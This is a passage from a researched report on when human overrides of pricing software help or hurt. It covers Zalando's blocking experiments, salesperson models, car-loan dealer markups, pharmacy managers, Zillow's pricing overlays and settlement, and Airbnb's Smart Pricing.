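To limit commercial risk, Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, began with overrides they expected to do badly. They used Zalando's forecasts to predict the difference in profit margin between each manager's price and the software's, ranked the overrides by this difference, and kept the bottom half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries.

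They sorted the products into 5,593 groups so that customers would seldom switch between groups, chose half of the groups at random, and blocked the overrides there for 15 days. The grouping matters because a customer who finds one black boot at full price may buy a similar one that is still discounted. If overrides were blocked for only one of the two boots, her switch would exaggerate the effect of blocking. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change the prices they proposed.

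Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%, or closer to 36% when the underlying estimate of 0.305 is converted from a logarithmic scale. The number of items sold fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%.

A modest change in profit can produce a percentage this large if profit was close to zero to begin with, because Huelden and colleagues divide the change by the size of the profit or loss they would have expected without blocking. The table shows two invented cases that match their percentages and assumes that costs fall in proportion to the number of items sold.

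| | Starting from a small profit | Starting from a small loss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue with overrides | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Costs with overrides | €983.44 | €1,029.07 |
| Profit with overrides | €16.56 | −€29.07 |
| Revenue after blocking (60% lower) | €400 | €400 |
| Costs after blocking (65% lower) | €344.20 | €360.17 |
| Profit after blocking | €55.80 | €39.83 |
| Gain from blocking | €39.24 | €68.90 |

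In both columns, the gain is 237% of the starting profit or loss, but only 4–7% of the original revenue. The second column may be closer to what happened. Huelden and colleagues also split these overrides into a worse and a better half, and note that without blocking, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss, but they don't say which. If the worse half was losing money, as seems likely, their figures imply that the products in the experiment were losing money overall.

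The gain from blocking overrides was 58% smaller for the better half, so the forecasts were useful for separating bad overrides from less bad ones. Prices also varied more between countries without the managers' uniform discounts, which fits the idea that these discounts were part of the problem.

The results cover only 15 days, which probably favours blocking. Category managers often cut prices because Zalando has too much of a product. A boot that stays unsold at a higher price might need a larger discount later, which these results would not include.

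### Blocking every override

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, or around five million product-country combinations. Managers had proposed and approved overrides for about 7% of these combinations. For 13 days, Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group.

On these products, blocking raised prices by about 14% and reduced revenue by 38%. Profit fell by an estimated 12.7%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%, so the experiment doesn't show whether overrides as a whole helped or hurt. A simpler comparison, using only the days of the experiment, gives a fall in profit of about 30%, but the blocked group seems to have been earning less before the experiment started, and the main estimate allows for this.

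Huelden and colleagues then split the overrides by predicted quality.

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, bottom half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −38% | −12.7% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, bottom half | −21% | +10.5% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, top half | −51% | −32.1% |

The last row is good evidence that some overrides are valuable, because profit fell by about a third without them. The evidence against the bottom half is weaker than the first experiment suggested. Both experiments blocked the bottom half of the same ranking, but the gain was 237% in the first and 10.5% in the second. Huelden and colleagues think the second experiment had too few of these products to detect an effect. The managers' discounts also seem to have been smaller in the second experiment, since blocking them raised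 prices only about half as much. The 237% figure is therefore a poor guide to what bad overrides usually cost.

The study is a discussion paper from March 2024, and Normann and colleagues were still citing that version in October 2025.

### What made the good overrides good

One explanation is that category managers have information the software lacks, such as knowledge of fashion trends. But Zalando used its own forecasts to predict which overrides would do well. If a forecast showed that a manager's price would earn more than the software's, it is odd that the software hadn't recommended that price.

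Huelden and colleagues think the guardrails explain this. Suppose the software would cut a coat from €100 to €60, but a limit on weekly changes stops it at €80. A manager who knows that the coat has gone out of fashion can go straight to €60. Her override adds information, but it also bypasses the limit. Zalando might have captured part of the gain without her by relaxing the limit when the forecast had little uncertainty. The experiments don't separate the value of managers' knowledge from the value of their freedom to bypass the limit.

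They do suggest a practical rule, which is to let promising overrides through and block the rest. Suppose the top and bottom halves would each earn €100 if Zalando allowed every override. The second experiment's estimates then give these profits:

| Policy | Bottom half | Top half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every override | €100 | €100 | €200 |
| Block every override | €110.50 | €67.90 | €178.40 |
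| Block only the bottom half | €110.50 | €100 | €210.50 |

The extra €10.50 could be due to chance, so blocking the bottom half may not be better than allowing everything. Its advantage over blocking everything is much clearer.

The weakness of this rule is that it uses the forecast to evaluate overrides that are meant to correct the forecast. If a manager knows about a trend that is missing from the forecast, her override may be rated as poor and blocked. The bottom half could contain a few excellent overrides among many bad ones. A firm could check by letting through a small random share of the low-rated overrides and measuring their results. In the experiments, managers didn't know that Zalando was blocking their prices. Under a permanent rule they would eventually notice, and they might stop proposing unusual prices.

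### Salespeople and models of themselves

Another way to use both people and software is to decide in advance which of them should set each price. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer studied this at an American metals retailer with 17 salespeople. The company cuts aluminium and steel to order for industrial customers and has no price catalogue, so salespeople set a new price for each request.

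Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used 16 months of records, containing nearly 140,000 pricing decisions, to build a separate model of each salesperson. Each model estimated how much weight the salesperson gave to factors such as metal cost, order size and the customer's identity. The models did not use data on whether customers had accepted the prices, so they reproduced each salesperson's habits, good or bad. But they applied those habits consistently, whereas a salesperson might charge too much one afternoon to make up for losses that morning.

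The experiment lasted eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes. The salesperson first entered her own price. For about 58% of quotes, chosen at random, she then received an email showing her model's price and could accept it, keep her own or type in another. For the other quotes, she received a similar email without the model's price, so any benefit from simply looking again would appear in both groups.

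When salespeople saw the model's price, profit on each product in a quote was an average of $10.95 (11%) higher. They moved towards the model's price in only about 19.5% of these quotes. If the whole gain came from those quotes, it averaged about $56 per product, more than half of the usual profit of roughly $100. That is a large gain for a model that had no information the salespeople lacked. The $10.95 difference was statistically significant, but the company would need a longer trial to know whether it would last.

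Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer compared all the quotes in each group, including those where salespeople ignored the model. Comparing accepted recommendations with refused ones would have brought back the selection problem. In an earlier version of the research, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* (2018), Karlinsky Shichor found that salespeople were more likely to follow the model for customers they contacted often or for commonly bought types of product. The accepted recommendations were therefore more often for routine orders.

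Seeing the model's price helped in this experiment, but because nobody had to use that price, the experiment doesn't show whether overriding it helped. To find out, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated how customers would have responded to other prices. In these simulations, using the model's price for every quote earned 4.9% more profit than using the salespeople's own prices, and having a second model assign each quote to either the salesperson or her model earned 7.8% more. The second model tended to give salespeople the complicated orders, such as those with many items or those that needed cutting, where talking to the customer is more likely to reveal something useful.

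The salespeople's judgement still matters in this arrangement, but they no longer oversee the software. The second model selects the orders they see, and they can't overrule their own model on the rest.

### How good was the original price?

An override may look valuable only because the price it replaced was poor. The car-loan study is the clearest example. Dealers had little freedom to change the rates on loans that manufacturers subsidised. On the other loans, they changed the lender's rate about 60% of the time, raising it more than twice as often as they lowered it. Phillips and colleagues calculated what the lender would have earned under other arrangements, using their corrected estimates of how borrowers respond to rates.

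| How the rate is set | Profit compared with actual profit |
|---|---|
| Lender's own rate, with no dealer changes | −8.9% |
| Predicted rate without negotiation | −11.3% |
| Rate optimised centrally | +20.0% |
| Rate optimised centrally, plus dealer changes | +20.6% |

The first two rows suggest dealers improved on the lender's prices. The last two suggest dealers would have added almost nothing to a well-chosen central rate. Phillips likewise said in Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014) that negotiation adds much less value when a company already uses its data well.

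These are estimates from a model, because the lender never charged the optimised rates. The lender also set its own rates knowing that dealers would change them, so it might have chosen different ones if dealers couldn't. The 20.6% is especially rough because it adds the adjustments dealers made to the old rates on top of the optimised ones, and dealers would probably have adjusted better rates differently.

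Nearly all of the dealers' contribution came from the safest borrowers, whose rates they raised by about 14% on average (from 5% to 5.7%, for example). They lowered rates for the riskiest borrowers by about 6%, and the lender would have earned slightly more from that group at its own rates. Phillips and colleagues suggest that dealers paid less attention to the risk of default because they didn't bear it directly.

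### Learning from the results

Overrides can also fail because managers misjudge how customers will respond. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (Liang, Wang and Li, 2024) describes an experiment at a large Chinese pharmacy chain that normally set the same prices in all its shops. From September to December 2018, the chain let the managers of ten shops set their own prices for 48 non-prescription drugs within fixed ranges. The managers knew their neighbourhoods, and their commission on shop revenue gave them a reason to use that knowledge.

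For two months, they changed little. In November and December, they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7% on average, compared with similar drugs in the same shops whose prices headquarters still controlled. Sales of these drugs fell by 7.5% and, by the study's estimate, revenue fell by 28.7%. That estimate looks too large, because a 5.7% rise in price and a 7.5% fall in sales would normally reduce revenue by only about 2%. Averaging over many days with few or no sales may have distorted it, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

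The increases were concentrated in shops with ten or fewer competitors nearby. Those managers were probably right that their customers had fewer alternatives, but they overestimated how much more they could charge. Managers who had worked for the chain longer than average made no significant increases. Experience may have helped them, although the chain also tended to put experienced managers in larger or newer shops, which may have been easier to run.

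Liang and colleagues suspect that the managers focused on the price, which they could see, and gave too little thought to demand, which they had to estimate. They tested this online with 190 people who set prices for imaginary products. Participants raised prices by 3.6% on average when information about competitors and demand was on the screen, and by 5.6% when they had to click and wait for it. In another experiment, participants priced the same product 20 times and saw its sales after each decision. When the best price was below the starting one, they lowered their price towards it by about 0.5% a round.

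Managers seldom get such clear feedback. In the online game, demand depended only on the price, whereas a pharmacy's sales also depend on the weather, the season and nearby competitors. A manager who raises a price just before a flu outbreak may wrongly credit the new price for sales that the outbreak caused. Randomly blocking some overrides would give researchers better data, and would also give managers better feedback if the firm showed them the results. At Zara, too, a revenue score changed managers' behaviour only once they had a comparison with the previous year.

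The software also learns from overrides, because a manager's price change affects sales and therefore the data behind later recommendations. According to an analysis summarised by Charles River Associates, a consultancy, early overrides can be useful because they provide data on how customers respond to prices the software wouldn't have tried. Later overrides are most useful when they correct the software's mistakes. Managers whose judgments are too close to the software's recommendations add little information, while heavily biased managers may distort what it learns. Blocking every low-rated override could therefore limit the software's learning, because it would have less data on unusual prices.

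Overrides are most likely to help when the person making them has relevant information that the software lacks and can find out afterwards whether the override was right. It also helps if the firm can predict which overrides will fail, because it can then block only those. This last condition may hold outside pricing. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), by Kesavan and Kushwaha, reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose software recommended which products to stop stocking. According to Liang and colleagues, letting merchants override the software reduced profit overall but raised it for products in their growth stage. The software had less sales history for products like these, so the merchants' knowledge was probably more useful.

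### Better for whom?

All these studies measure overrides by the firm's profit or revenue, which doesn't show whether customers are better off. When Zalando blocked the least promising overrides, its profit rose, but prices were about 30% higher and customers bought about a third as much. The blocked overrides were often discounts that shoppers liked. At the pharmacies, the managers' changes left customers paying more and the chain earning less.

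With car loans, an override that makes more profit usually means that a borrower pays more interest. In *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, Low, Lanning and colleagues (2020) found that many consumers respond much less to finance charges than to the price of the car. Dealers who raise the interest rate may therefore profit as much from customers' inattention as from any knowledge of what the loan is worth to them. Dealers' freedom over rates has also led to class-action lawsuits alleging discrimination.

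Taking that freedom away doesn't help every borrower. Jiang, Wei and colleagues studied several banks that stopped dealers from marking up rates and instead paid them a fixed percentage of each loan. Interest rates fell for borrowers with low credit scores and rose for those with high ones. This is roughly the opposite of what the study by Phillips and colleagues would suggest, since dealers in that study had raised rates mainly for safe borrowers. The two studies cover different lenders, and a bank that changes how it pays dealers may also change its own rates.

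The banks' share of the market then fell among borrowers with low scores, who were getting cheaper loans, and rose among those with high scores, who were paying more. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the dealers' influence over which loan a customer takes, since a dealer who can no longer change a bank's rate can still recommend a different bank.

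## Who raised Zillow's offers above the model's price?

The car dealers and Zalando's category managers changed prices for customers or products they dealt with themselves. At Zillow, an American property website that also bought and resold homes until 2021, the largest changes allegedly came from higher up. Investors who sued the company say that its managers had the system add an extra amount, called an overlay, to the price that its software and pricing analysts had produced, and that the analysts could not remove it.

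Most of the detail comes from investors who sued Zillow. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, filed by lead plaintiff Jaeger (2022), draws on press reports and five unnamed former employees. The reporters also relied on unnamed staff, so several accounts may come from the same people. Zillow denied fraud and agreed to settle in October 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, so what follows is alleged, except for figures and statements that Zillow published.

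### How Zillow set a bid

Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It made a cash offer to the owner, repaired the home and resold it quickly. It usually arrived at the offer in four steps:

1. The Zestimate, Zillow's published computer estimate of a home's value, gave a starting figure.
2. Pricing analysts adjusted that figure for the particular home.
3. Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow then offered the owner the price at which it expected to resell.
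4. If the owner was interested, a team inspected the home and listed the repairs it needed. Zillow subtracted their cost and made a final offer.

One former analyst said that he filled in a pricing spreadsheet, and a machine-learning algorithm then produced the adjusted offer. Software was therefore used both before and after the analysts' work. From February 2021, the Zestimate itself served as the first offer for some homes, about 900,000 by June.

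Zillow planned to make money on these deals from fees rather than rising prices. It aimed for a return within 2% of zero on each home, which left little room for error. On a $400,000 home, that meant a gain or loss of at most $8,000, while a forecast 5% too high would cost $20,000.

In early 2021 Zillow's chief analytics officer said its offers were very accurate. When owners turned Zillow down and sold elsewhere, he said, their homes went for within 1% of its offer. This comparison leaves out the owners who accepted. An owner who knows the roof leaks is more likely to take a generous offer, and Zillow's mistake on that home would not show up in the figures.

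### Project Ketchup

In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 1,856 homes, barely more than the 1,789 it bought the quarter before, and fell behind its target. A senior manager called the situation "code red", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Jaeger quotes. Yet Zillow was earning more per home than it had planned, with a return of 5.49% before interest.

Zillow's bids were too low to attract enough sellers, and the homes it did buy resold at a large profit, probably because home prices were rising faster than its models forecast. A former data scientist at the company said staff reached this conclusion at the time.

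Zillow therefore had a good reason to bid more. Paying about 3.5% more would have brought the return down to the 2% limit, and about 5.5% more would have brought it to zero. Zillow called its plan to speed up purchases Project Ketchup, which employees took as a pun on catching up with Opendoor, its largest competitor.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow programmed its system to make automatic additions to its offers, including a "gross pricing overlay" of up to 7%. The data scientist, speaking from memory, believed that the first overlay, around the end of May, raised offers by about 4% on average, and that the total was 7–8% by July. His figure may be higher because it combines several overlays and the newspaper's 7% refers to only one.

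If he was right, the first overlay was about the size needed to correct the low bids. The July total went further and would have produced a loss of about 2% per home even if prices had kept rising as they had for the homes sold in the first quarter. Zillow may also have counted some of the same price growth twice, because the new Zestimate it launched in June reacted faster to the market. The data scientist said that Zillow raised its offers with the overlays rather than by adjusting its algorithms.

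Zillow could also raise its final offers by deducting less for repairs. A renovation manager said the average repair budget in his area fell from $8,000–10,000 per home to about $4,500. The table shows how the two changes would combine for a hypothetical home.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected resale price | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Overlay of 7.5% | $0 | +$30,000 |
| Deduction for repairs | −$9,000 | −$4,500 |
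| Final offer | $391,000 | $425,500 |

The owner would receive $34,500 more for the same home, although neither the Zestimate nor the analyst's valuation had changed.

Zillow's purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, about five times the first-quarter number. The overlays were probably a major reason, but Zillow was also hiring heavily and expected the new Zestimate to make about 30% more homes eligible for an immediate offer.

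Rising purchases also made the overpayment harder to notice. A landlord who overprices an apartment can see that it stands empty, but when a company bids too much for a home, the owner accepts, the purchase counts towards the target, and the company finds out only when it tries to resell. The data scientist's team tracked progress towards the targets on a daily dashboard, and the measures he listed were mostly counts of requests, offers, acceptances and purchases.

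### The analysts' objections

The former analyst, who priced homes in a western region, first noticed the additions around March 2021. He read in a weekly email that he should not be alarmed if his values changed. The spreadsheet now contained a figure from the Offer Calibration System, which the data scientist described as one part of the overlay. The analyst could change other figures in the spreadsheet but not this one.

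At first, the additions were around $10,000 and affected about 10% of offers. By the summer they affected almost half, and by September 90%. The analyst once valued a home at $800,000 and saw the system add $75,000, or 9.4%. The largest addition he remembered was $100,000. The data scientist dated the first overlay about two months later than the analyst did, but the analyst said the early additions were small and rare, so a colleague looking at national averages could have missed them.

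Analysts complained in a Slack channel that the additions were too high. The machine-learning team replied that the system was working and the amounts were correct. The analyst also complained to his own manager, who did not follow up. The data scientist asked his supervisor whether Zillow was worried about overpricing. The supervisor said the decision was not his and the company was now willing to take more risk. In the south-east, a renovation manager heard local managers say that Zillow was overpaying on purpose, at its leadership's direction.

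These answers conflict. If the machine-learning team was right, Zillow was paying what the homes would soon be worth, whereas the local managers' account means it was knowingly paying more to win market share. An analyst could have challenged the first answer with sales data and the second by questioning the strategy. But objections about accuracy went to a team that defended the calculation, and people who asked about the strategy were told that someone else had decided it.

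Zillow assessed the analyst partly on the accuracy of his valuations, and he said large additions hurt his score. The company was therefore holding him responsible for an amount he could not change. Unlike the manager in the earlier example, who follows a doubtful recommendation to avoid blame, the analyst could not refuse.

Zillow also asked him to review homes that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days. He always concluded that the home would have sold at his price, and he blamed the amount added to it. His reviews are useful evidence, but he was judging his own work, and a home may fail to sell for other reasons, such as stained carpets that Zillow had decided not to replace. The owner might also have refused his lower price, in which case Zillow would never have owned the home.

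### Did people override the algorithm?

The simplest account of Zillow's losses is that the algorithm worked and people overrode it. Jaeger quotes Business Insider as blaming "the overexuberance of human managers" more than any glitch in the software. In a 2024 order, which Zillow reproduced in the *Appendix* to its Supreme Court petition, Judge Thomas Zilly summarized similar allegations that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%.

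This account leaves out the analysts. Managers approved a rule that software applied to thousands of homes, and nobody alleges that a manager looked at each home and raised the price by hand. To a manager, people had overruled the model, but to the analyst who entered $800,000 and got $875,000 back from the spreadsheet, the system had overruled him.

It is also uncertain how far people, rather than a model, set the additions. The data scientist believed that the pricing team and a vice-president chose the amounts. The analyst thought that they reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of home values 60 to 90 days ahead, although he could not give a specific basis for this. If he was right, the additions were an adjustment from one model to the price from another. The machine-learning team defended the amounts, which fits his view, but a team might also defend a figure that managers had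 asked it to produce.

For a 7.5% addition to be only a forecast of price growth over 90 days, prices would have to rise by about 2.4% a month on top of any growth the other models already included, which is hard to believe as a national average. Over six months, which is possible if the owner chose a late closing date, the figure is about 1.2% a month, which is less hard to believe. The additions could also have corrected for Zestimates that were already too low on the day of the offer.

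How the additions changed over time would be better evidence. An honest forecast of price growth should shrink when growth slows, whether or not the company has met its target, while an amount meant to increase purchases should shrink once purchases have caught up. The data scientist thought that Project Ketchup unofficially ended around August, when managers knew they would reach the target, but that the overlay stayed. The analyst said the additions continued until November. Additions that continued this way fit neither explanation well. Managers may have left the overlay in place because nobody had the job of removing it.

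When Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it was closing Zillow Offers, it gave a different reason for its losses. It said it had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough for the business to be safe. It wrote down its homes by $304 million. Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm, links the write-down to the homes bought in the third quarter, which works out to about $31,000 per home. Zillow expected to lose another $240–265 million on homes it was due to buy in the fourth quarter.

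Judge Zilly noted that Zillow had disclosed overpaying by 5–7% on average, about the same percentage as the overlays. The match supports the investors, but a forecast that missed a slowdown could produce a loss of the same size.

Delays added to the losses. Former staff said Zillow had cut what it paid contractors, by about 20% according to one former employee, and that many contractors then refused its jobs. Each day a home waited for repairs cost about $225, so an extra 60 days would cost $13,500. That is 3.4% of the price of a $400,000 home, which is more than Zillow's 2% limit. Zillow blamed the backlog on shortages of labour and supplies.

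The investors' explanation and Zillow's can both be true. A company that can't forecast prices well will sometimes bid too much, and an overlay makes those overbids larger and more frequent. Most plausibly, the overlays began as a reasonable correction to low bids, and managers let them grow because they wanted more homes. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because it depends on former employees who haven't testified at trial.

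### The investors' case

The lawsuit was about what Zillow told its shareholders, so a trial might not have settled who controlled the bids. In August 2021, Zillow attributed its record purchases partly to stronger pricing models. The investors argued this was misleading because the overlays had produced much of the increase. Zillow's lawyers said the company had made a business decision and disclosed the risks, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*.

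A federal court in Seattle let the claims proceed in December 2022, as Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* records. In August 2024 Judge Zilly certified a class, allowing Jaeger to sue on behalf of everyone who had bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 and lost money as a result. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the certification in September 2025.

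Zillow argued on appeal that it did not disclose its manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, after that period had ended, so those disclosures could not have caused the earlier fall in its shares. The judges replied that the earlier announcements had already revealed how badly its pricing was going. Zillow's argument seems to accept that it used overlays, but not that they caused its losses or that it deceived anyone about them.

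Zillow petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court on 5 June 2026, according to the docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). In July a judge set a trial for September 2027. In early October the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, and on 28 October Zillow announced that it would pay $212.5 million to settle, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action over failed real*. Insurance would cover about $48 million of this. In its results a week later, Zillow (2026) put the net cost at $165 million.

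The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Zillow announced it, and shareholders would be able to object or leave the class. If the court approves it, there will be no trial. By then, the courts had ruled on whether the claims could proceed and whether investors could sue as a group, but not on whether the allegations were true. A settlement would also make Zillow's internal records less likely to become public, and those records could show who chose the size of the overlays and why.

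### Who held the power to override?

According to the investors, whoever controlled the last change to the price at Zillow held the power to override. Analysts could change a valuation by any amount they judged right, but a later step changed it again. An analyst who expected an addition of $75,000 could in theory have entered $725,000 to get an offer of $800,000, but he would have been recording a value he did not believe, and the people who set the additions could have raised them further.

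The managers, by contrast, could raise offers across a whole market but did not look at individual homes when they did so. Jaeger describes no step at which a person compared the final offer with the home and could stop it. An accurate record could therefore have shown that an analyst had reviewed every home even if nobody had reviewed the prices Zillow actually offered.

Control over the overlay also mattered much more than control over a single valuation. An analyst who overvalues one $400,000 home by 7.5% costs the company up to $30,000. Managers who approve the same percentage for 1,000 such homes risk $30 million, and the errors won't cancel out because they all go in the same direction. The override experiments at Zalando tested changes to selected products, so they provide little evidence about an increase that applies to nearly everything.

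Zillow had a limit on returns, the 2% either side of zero, but it could measure a return only after reselling the home. A limit on the gap between the analyst's valuation and the offer would have taken effect sooner. If Zillow had required a person to review any offer more than 5% above the valuation, someone would have reviewed the $875,000 offer before it reached the owner. That person would have needed the authority to lower the offer and a job that did not depend on meeting the purchase target. The analyst who reviewed unsold homes had evidence that the additions were too high, but he could not change the addition on the next home he priced.

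## Do small sellers use the prices that platforms suggest?

Most small sellers don't seem to use the prices that platforms suggest, at least on Airbnb, where the evidence is best. In a sample of listings from Austin, Texas, about a fifth used the platform's automatic pricing tool at any point in its first 21 months.

On Airbnb, people let homes or spare rooms for short stays and set their own prices. A host has more freedom than an analyst at Zillow or a property manager at a large landlord, because she can ignore every suggestion without a boss blaming her. She also keeps the profit from a good price, so a badly designed bonus can't explain why she turns down advice that would earn her more. But Airbnb takes a percentage of each booking, so its best price may differ from hers.

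### From price tips to Smart Pricing

In June 2015 Airbnb launched Price Tips, which suggested a price for each night based on local demand, the season and the home's location. Hosts had to accept each suggestion manually. In November Airbnb announced Smart Pricing, which changes prices automatically. Both tools used the same machine-learning model, according to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020).

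Carla Pellicano, who managed the product, explained the change in *Airbnb Makes it Easier for Hosts to Rake in the Cash* (Vanian, 2015). She said hosts had to update prices in their listings, potentially every day, which was "more work than our hosts wanted to take on".

With Smart Pricing, the host sets a minimum and a maximum price. If her range is $80–150, guests see $120 when the model suggests $120, $80 when it suggests $65, and $150 when it suggests $200. She can still set her own price for any night. The tool is therefore a form of auto-accept, but unlike RealPage's daily and weekly limits, the host's range prevents repeated small cuts from lowering the price below her minimum.

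Airbnb had a good argument for helping hosts set prices, because it could see the prices at which guests had booked. In *Launch Lessons with Carla Pellicano*, Pellicano recalls that hosts often set prices by looking up similar homes for the same night. But a search shows only homes that nobody has booked yet, so these hosts were comparing their homes with listings that might have been too expensive.

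### How many hosts use Smart Pricing

The most direct count comes from Kim's (2020) doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, *Cross-Market Impact and Technology Adoption in the Sharing Economy*. Kim randomly selected 275 listings in two East Austin zip codes and recorded from their web pages how the host had set each day's price. Between December 2015 and August 2017, 21.8% of the listings used Smart Pricing at least once. The share using it at any one time rose after the launch and then levelled off at 10–15%.

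Pellicano recalls a much higher figure, saying Airbnb "very quickly got to 40% of hosts", but she gives no date. Airbnb first offered the tool to a limited number of hosts, so her figure may be a share of only that group, or adoption may have been higher outside Austin. Kim's figure is more dependable because its place, period and definition are known, though it comes from a small sample of 275 listings in one part of one city.

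Later figures are weaker evidence. An Airbnb spokesperson told Tech Brew (2021), a technology news site, that the number of active American listings using Smart Pricing had grown by more than 50% in three years. Without the starting number or the growth in all listings, this doesn't show what share of listings used the tool. *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (2025) had no direct data on use, so it estimated use from the share of hosts who had low-priced listings and changed their prices daily, which was 16.7%. This method misses Smart Pricing users with expensive homes and may count hosts who use another company's software.

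These adoption rates count sellers who have switched a tool on, not the prices they accept. A host who leaves Smart Pricing off may still be influenced by it, because Airbnb shows its suggestion on the calendar page where she enters her own price. Kim found that before the launch, listings earned about $7 more a day when hosts set their own prices for particular dates than when they kept the standard price, a difference that could be due to chance. After the launch, the advantage was about $25 larger, or $17 larger after allowing for the host's experience. Kim concludes that seeing the suggestions helped. That is plausible, but Austin's South by Southwest festival in March may also explain some of the increase, because hosts set their own prices mostly for busy periods like this, and the data include two festivals after the launch and only one before it.

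### What happened to hosts who switched it on

Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, treated the launch of Smart Pricing as a natural experiment and compared how revenue changed for hosts who adopted it and hosts who didn't. They used data from Airbnb and the analytics company AirDNA on just over 9,000 properties in seven large American cities. Among adopters, the average nightly rate fell by 5.7% and average daily revenue rose by 8.6%.

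If the average price fell by 5.7% and average revenue rose by 8.6%, the number of booked nights must have risen by about 15%. For example, a host who charges $100 and fills 15 nights a month takes in $1,500. With these average changes, she would charge $94.30, fill about 17.3 nights and take in about $1,629.

Hosts chose whether to use Smart Pricing, so some of the increase may have other causes. For example, a host who decides to take letting more seriously might turn on Smart Pricing and replace her photos in the same week. The result also can't show what would happen if hosts who left the tool off turned it on, since they may have had good reasons to expect less from it.

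The study mainly examined the revenue gap between white and Black hosts, using an image-recognition model to infer each host's race from the profile photo. Before the pricing algorithm launched, white hosts earned $12.16 more a day than Black hosts with comparable properties and locations. Rotman Insights Hub's *Racial revenue gap narrowed with AirBnb pricing algorithm* reports that adopting the algorithm raised revenue by $13.92 a day for Black hosts and $5.22 for white hosts. The $8.70 difference between these gains closes about 71% of the gap.

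But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the pricing algorithm, and the revenue gap between white and Black hosts overall grew by 20% between July 2015 and August 2017 (Tech Brew, 2021). Zhang and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the difference in adoption, but the published average gains don't support this on their own. If 20% of white hosts and 11.8% of Black hosts adopted, which is 41% fewer, the average gain would be $1.04 across all white hosts and $1.64 across all Black hosts, so the gap would shrink by 60 cents. It would grow only if Black hosts were more than 62% less likely to adopt, so something else must have contributed. Adopters who cut their prices may have drawn guests away from non-adopters, or the gap may already have been growing.

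The algorithm didn't use race, nor did its suggestions differ by race. But guest demand was about 20% lower for Black hosts' properties than for equivalent ones, which Nitin Mehta, one of the researchers, attributes to discrimination by guests. Because of this difference in demand, a price that suits the average host will be wrong for both groups. Shunyuan Zhang made this point in INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue*, but she recommended that Airbnb leave the algorithm as it is and encourage more hosts to adopt the tool, according to The Varsity (2022), a student newspaper at the University of Toronto.

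### When a price cut helps Airbnb and hurts the host

The host who went from 15 nights to 17.3 took in $129 more, but she had laundry, messages and wear on the furniture for another 2.3 nights. If each extra night costs her more than about $57, she has lost money, even before Airbnb's fee.

Airbnb doesn't pay those costs. During the period most of these studies cover, it generally charged hosts and guests separate fees. It has since been moving hosts to a single 15.5% fee, which applied to about half of active listings by August 2026, according to Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb Q2 2026*. In Airbnb's example, a host who sets a price of $100 receives $84.50.

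Now take a host who fills three more nights a month for every $10 she cuts from her price.

| | Price of $100 | Price of $90 | Price of $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights booked | 15 | 18 | 22.5 |
| Guests pay | $1,500 | $1,620 | $1,687.50 |
| Airbnb's fee (15.5%) | $232.50 | $251.10 | $261.56 |
| Profit if each night costs the host $50 | $517.50 | $468.90 | $300.94 |
| Profit if each night costs the host $20 | $967.50 | $1,008.90 | $975.94 |

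Airbnb's fee is highest at $75, because that price brings in the most revenue. With these numbers, the host's best price is:

$75 + cost per night ÷ (2 × 0.845)

A host with no costs would agree with Airbnb on $75. One with costs of $20 would want about $87, and one with costs of $50 would want about $105. The disagreement grows with the host's costs, which Airbnb can't observe.

These costs seem to be substantial. Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, used hosts' pricing decisions in San Francisco to estimate a median cost of $37 a night, compared with a median price of $150. For a quarter of listings, the cost was above $64. Hosts can charge a separate cleaning fee, so Huang thinks the remaining cost is mostly the host's time.

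A second effect favours higher prices, because some of the extra guests at $90 may come from other Airbnb homes rather than hotels. If a guest would otherwise have paid $100 for a night in a neighbour's home, Airbnb loses $15.50 in fees on that booking. In the example, cutting the price from $100 to $90 earns Airbnb an extra $18.60, but the lost fees exceed that gain if more than 40% of the three extra nights come from such neighbours. A platform that took all its listings into account could therefore recommend higher prices than competing hosts would choose alone. Huang assumes that Airbnb doesn't do this, since it would amount to helping hosts collude, and *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* also describes the suggestions as aimed at each host's individual objectives.

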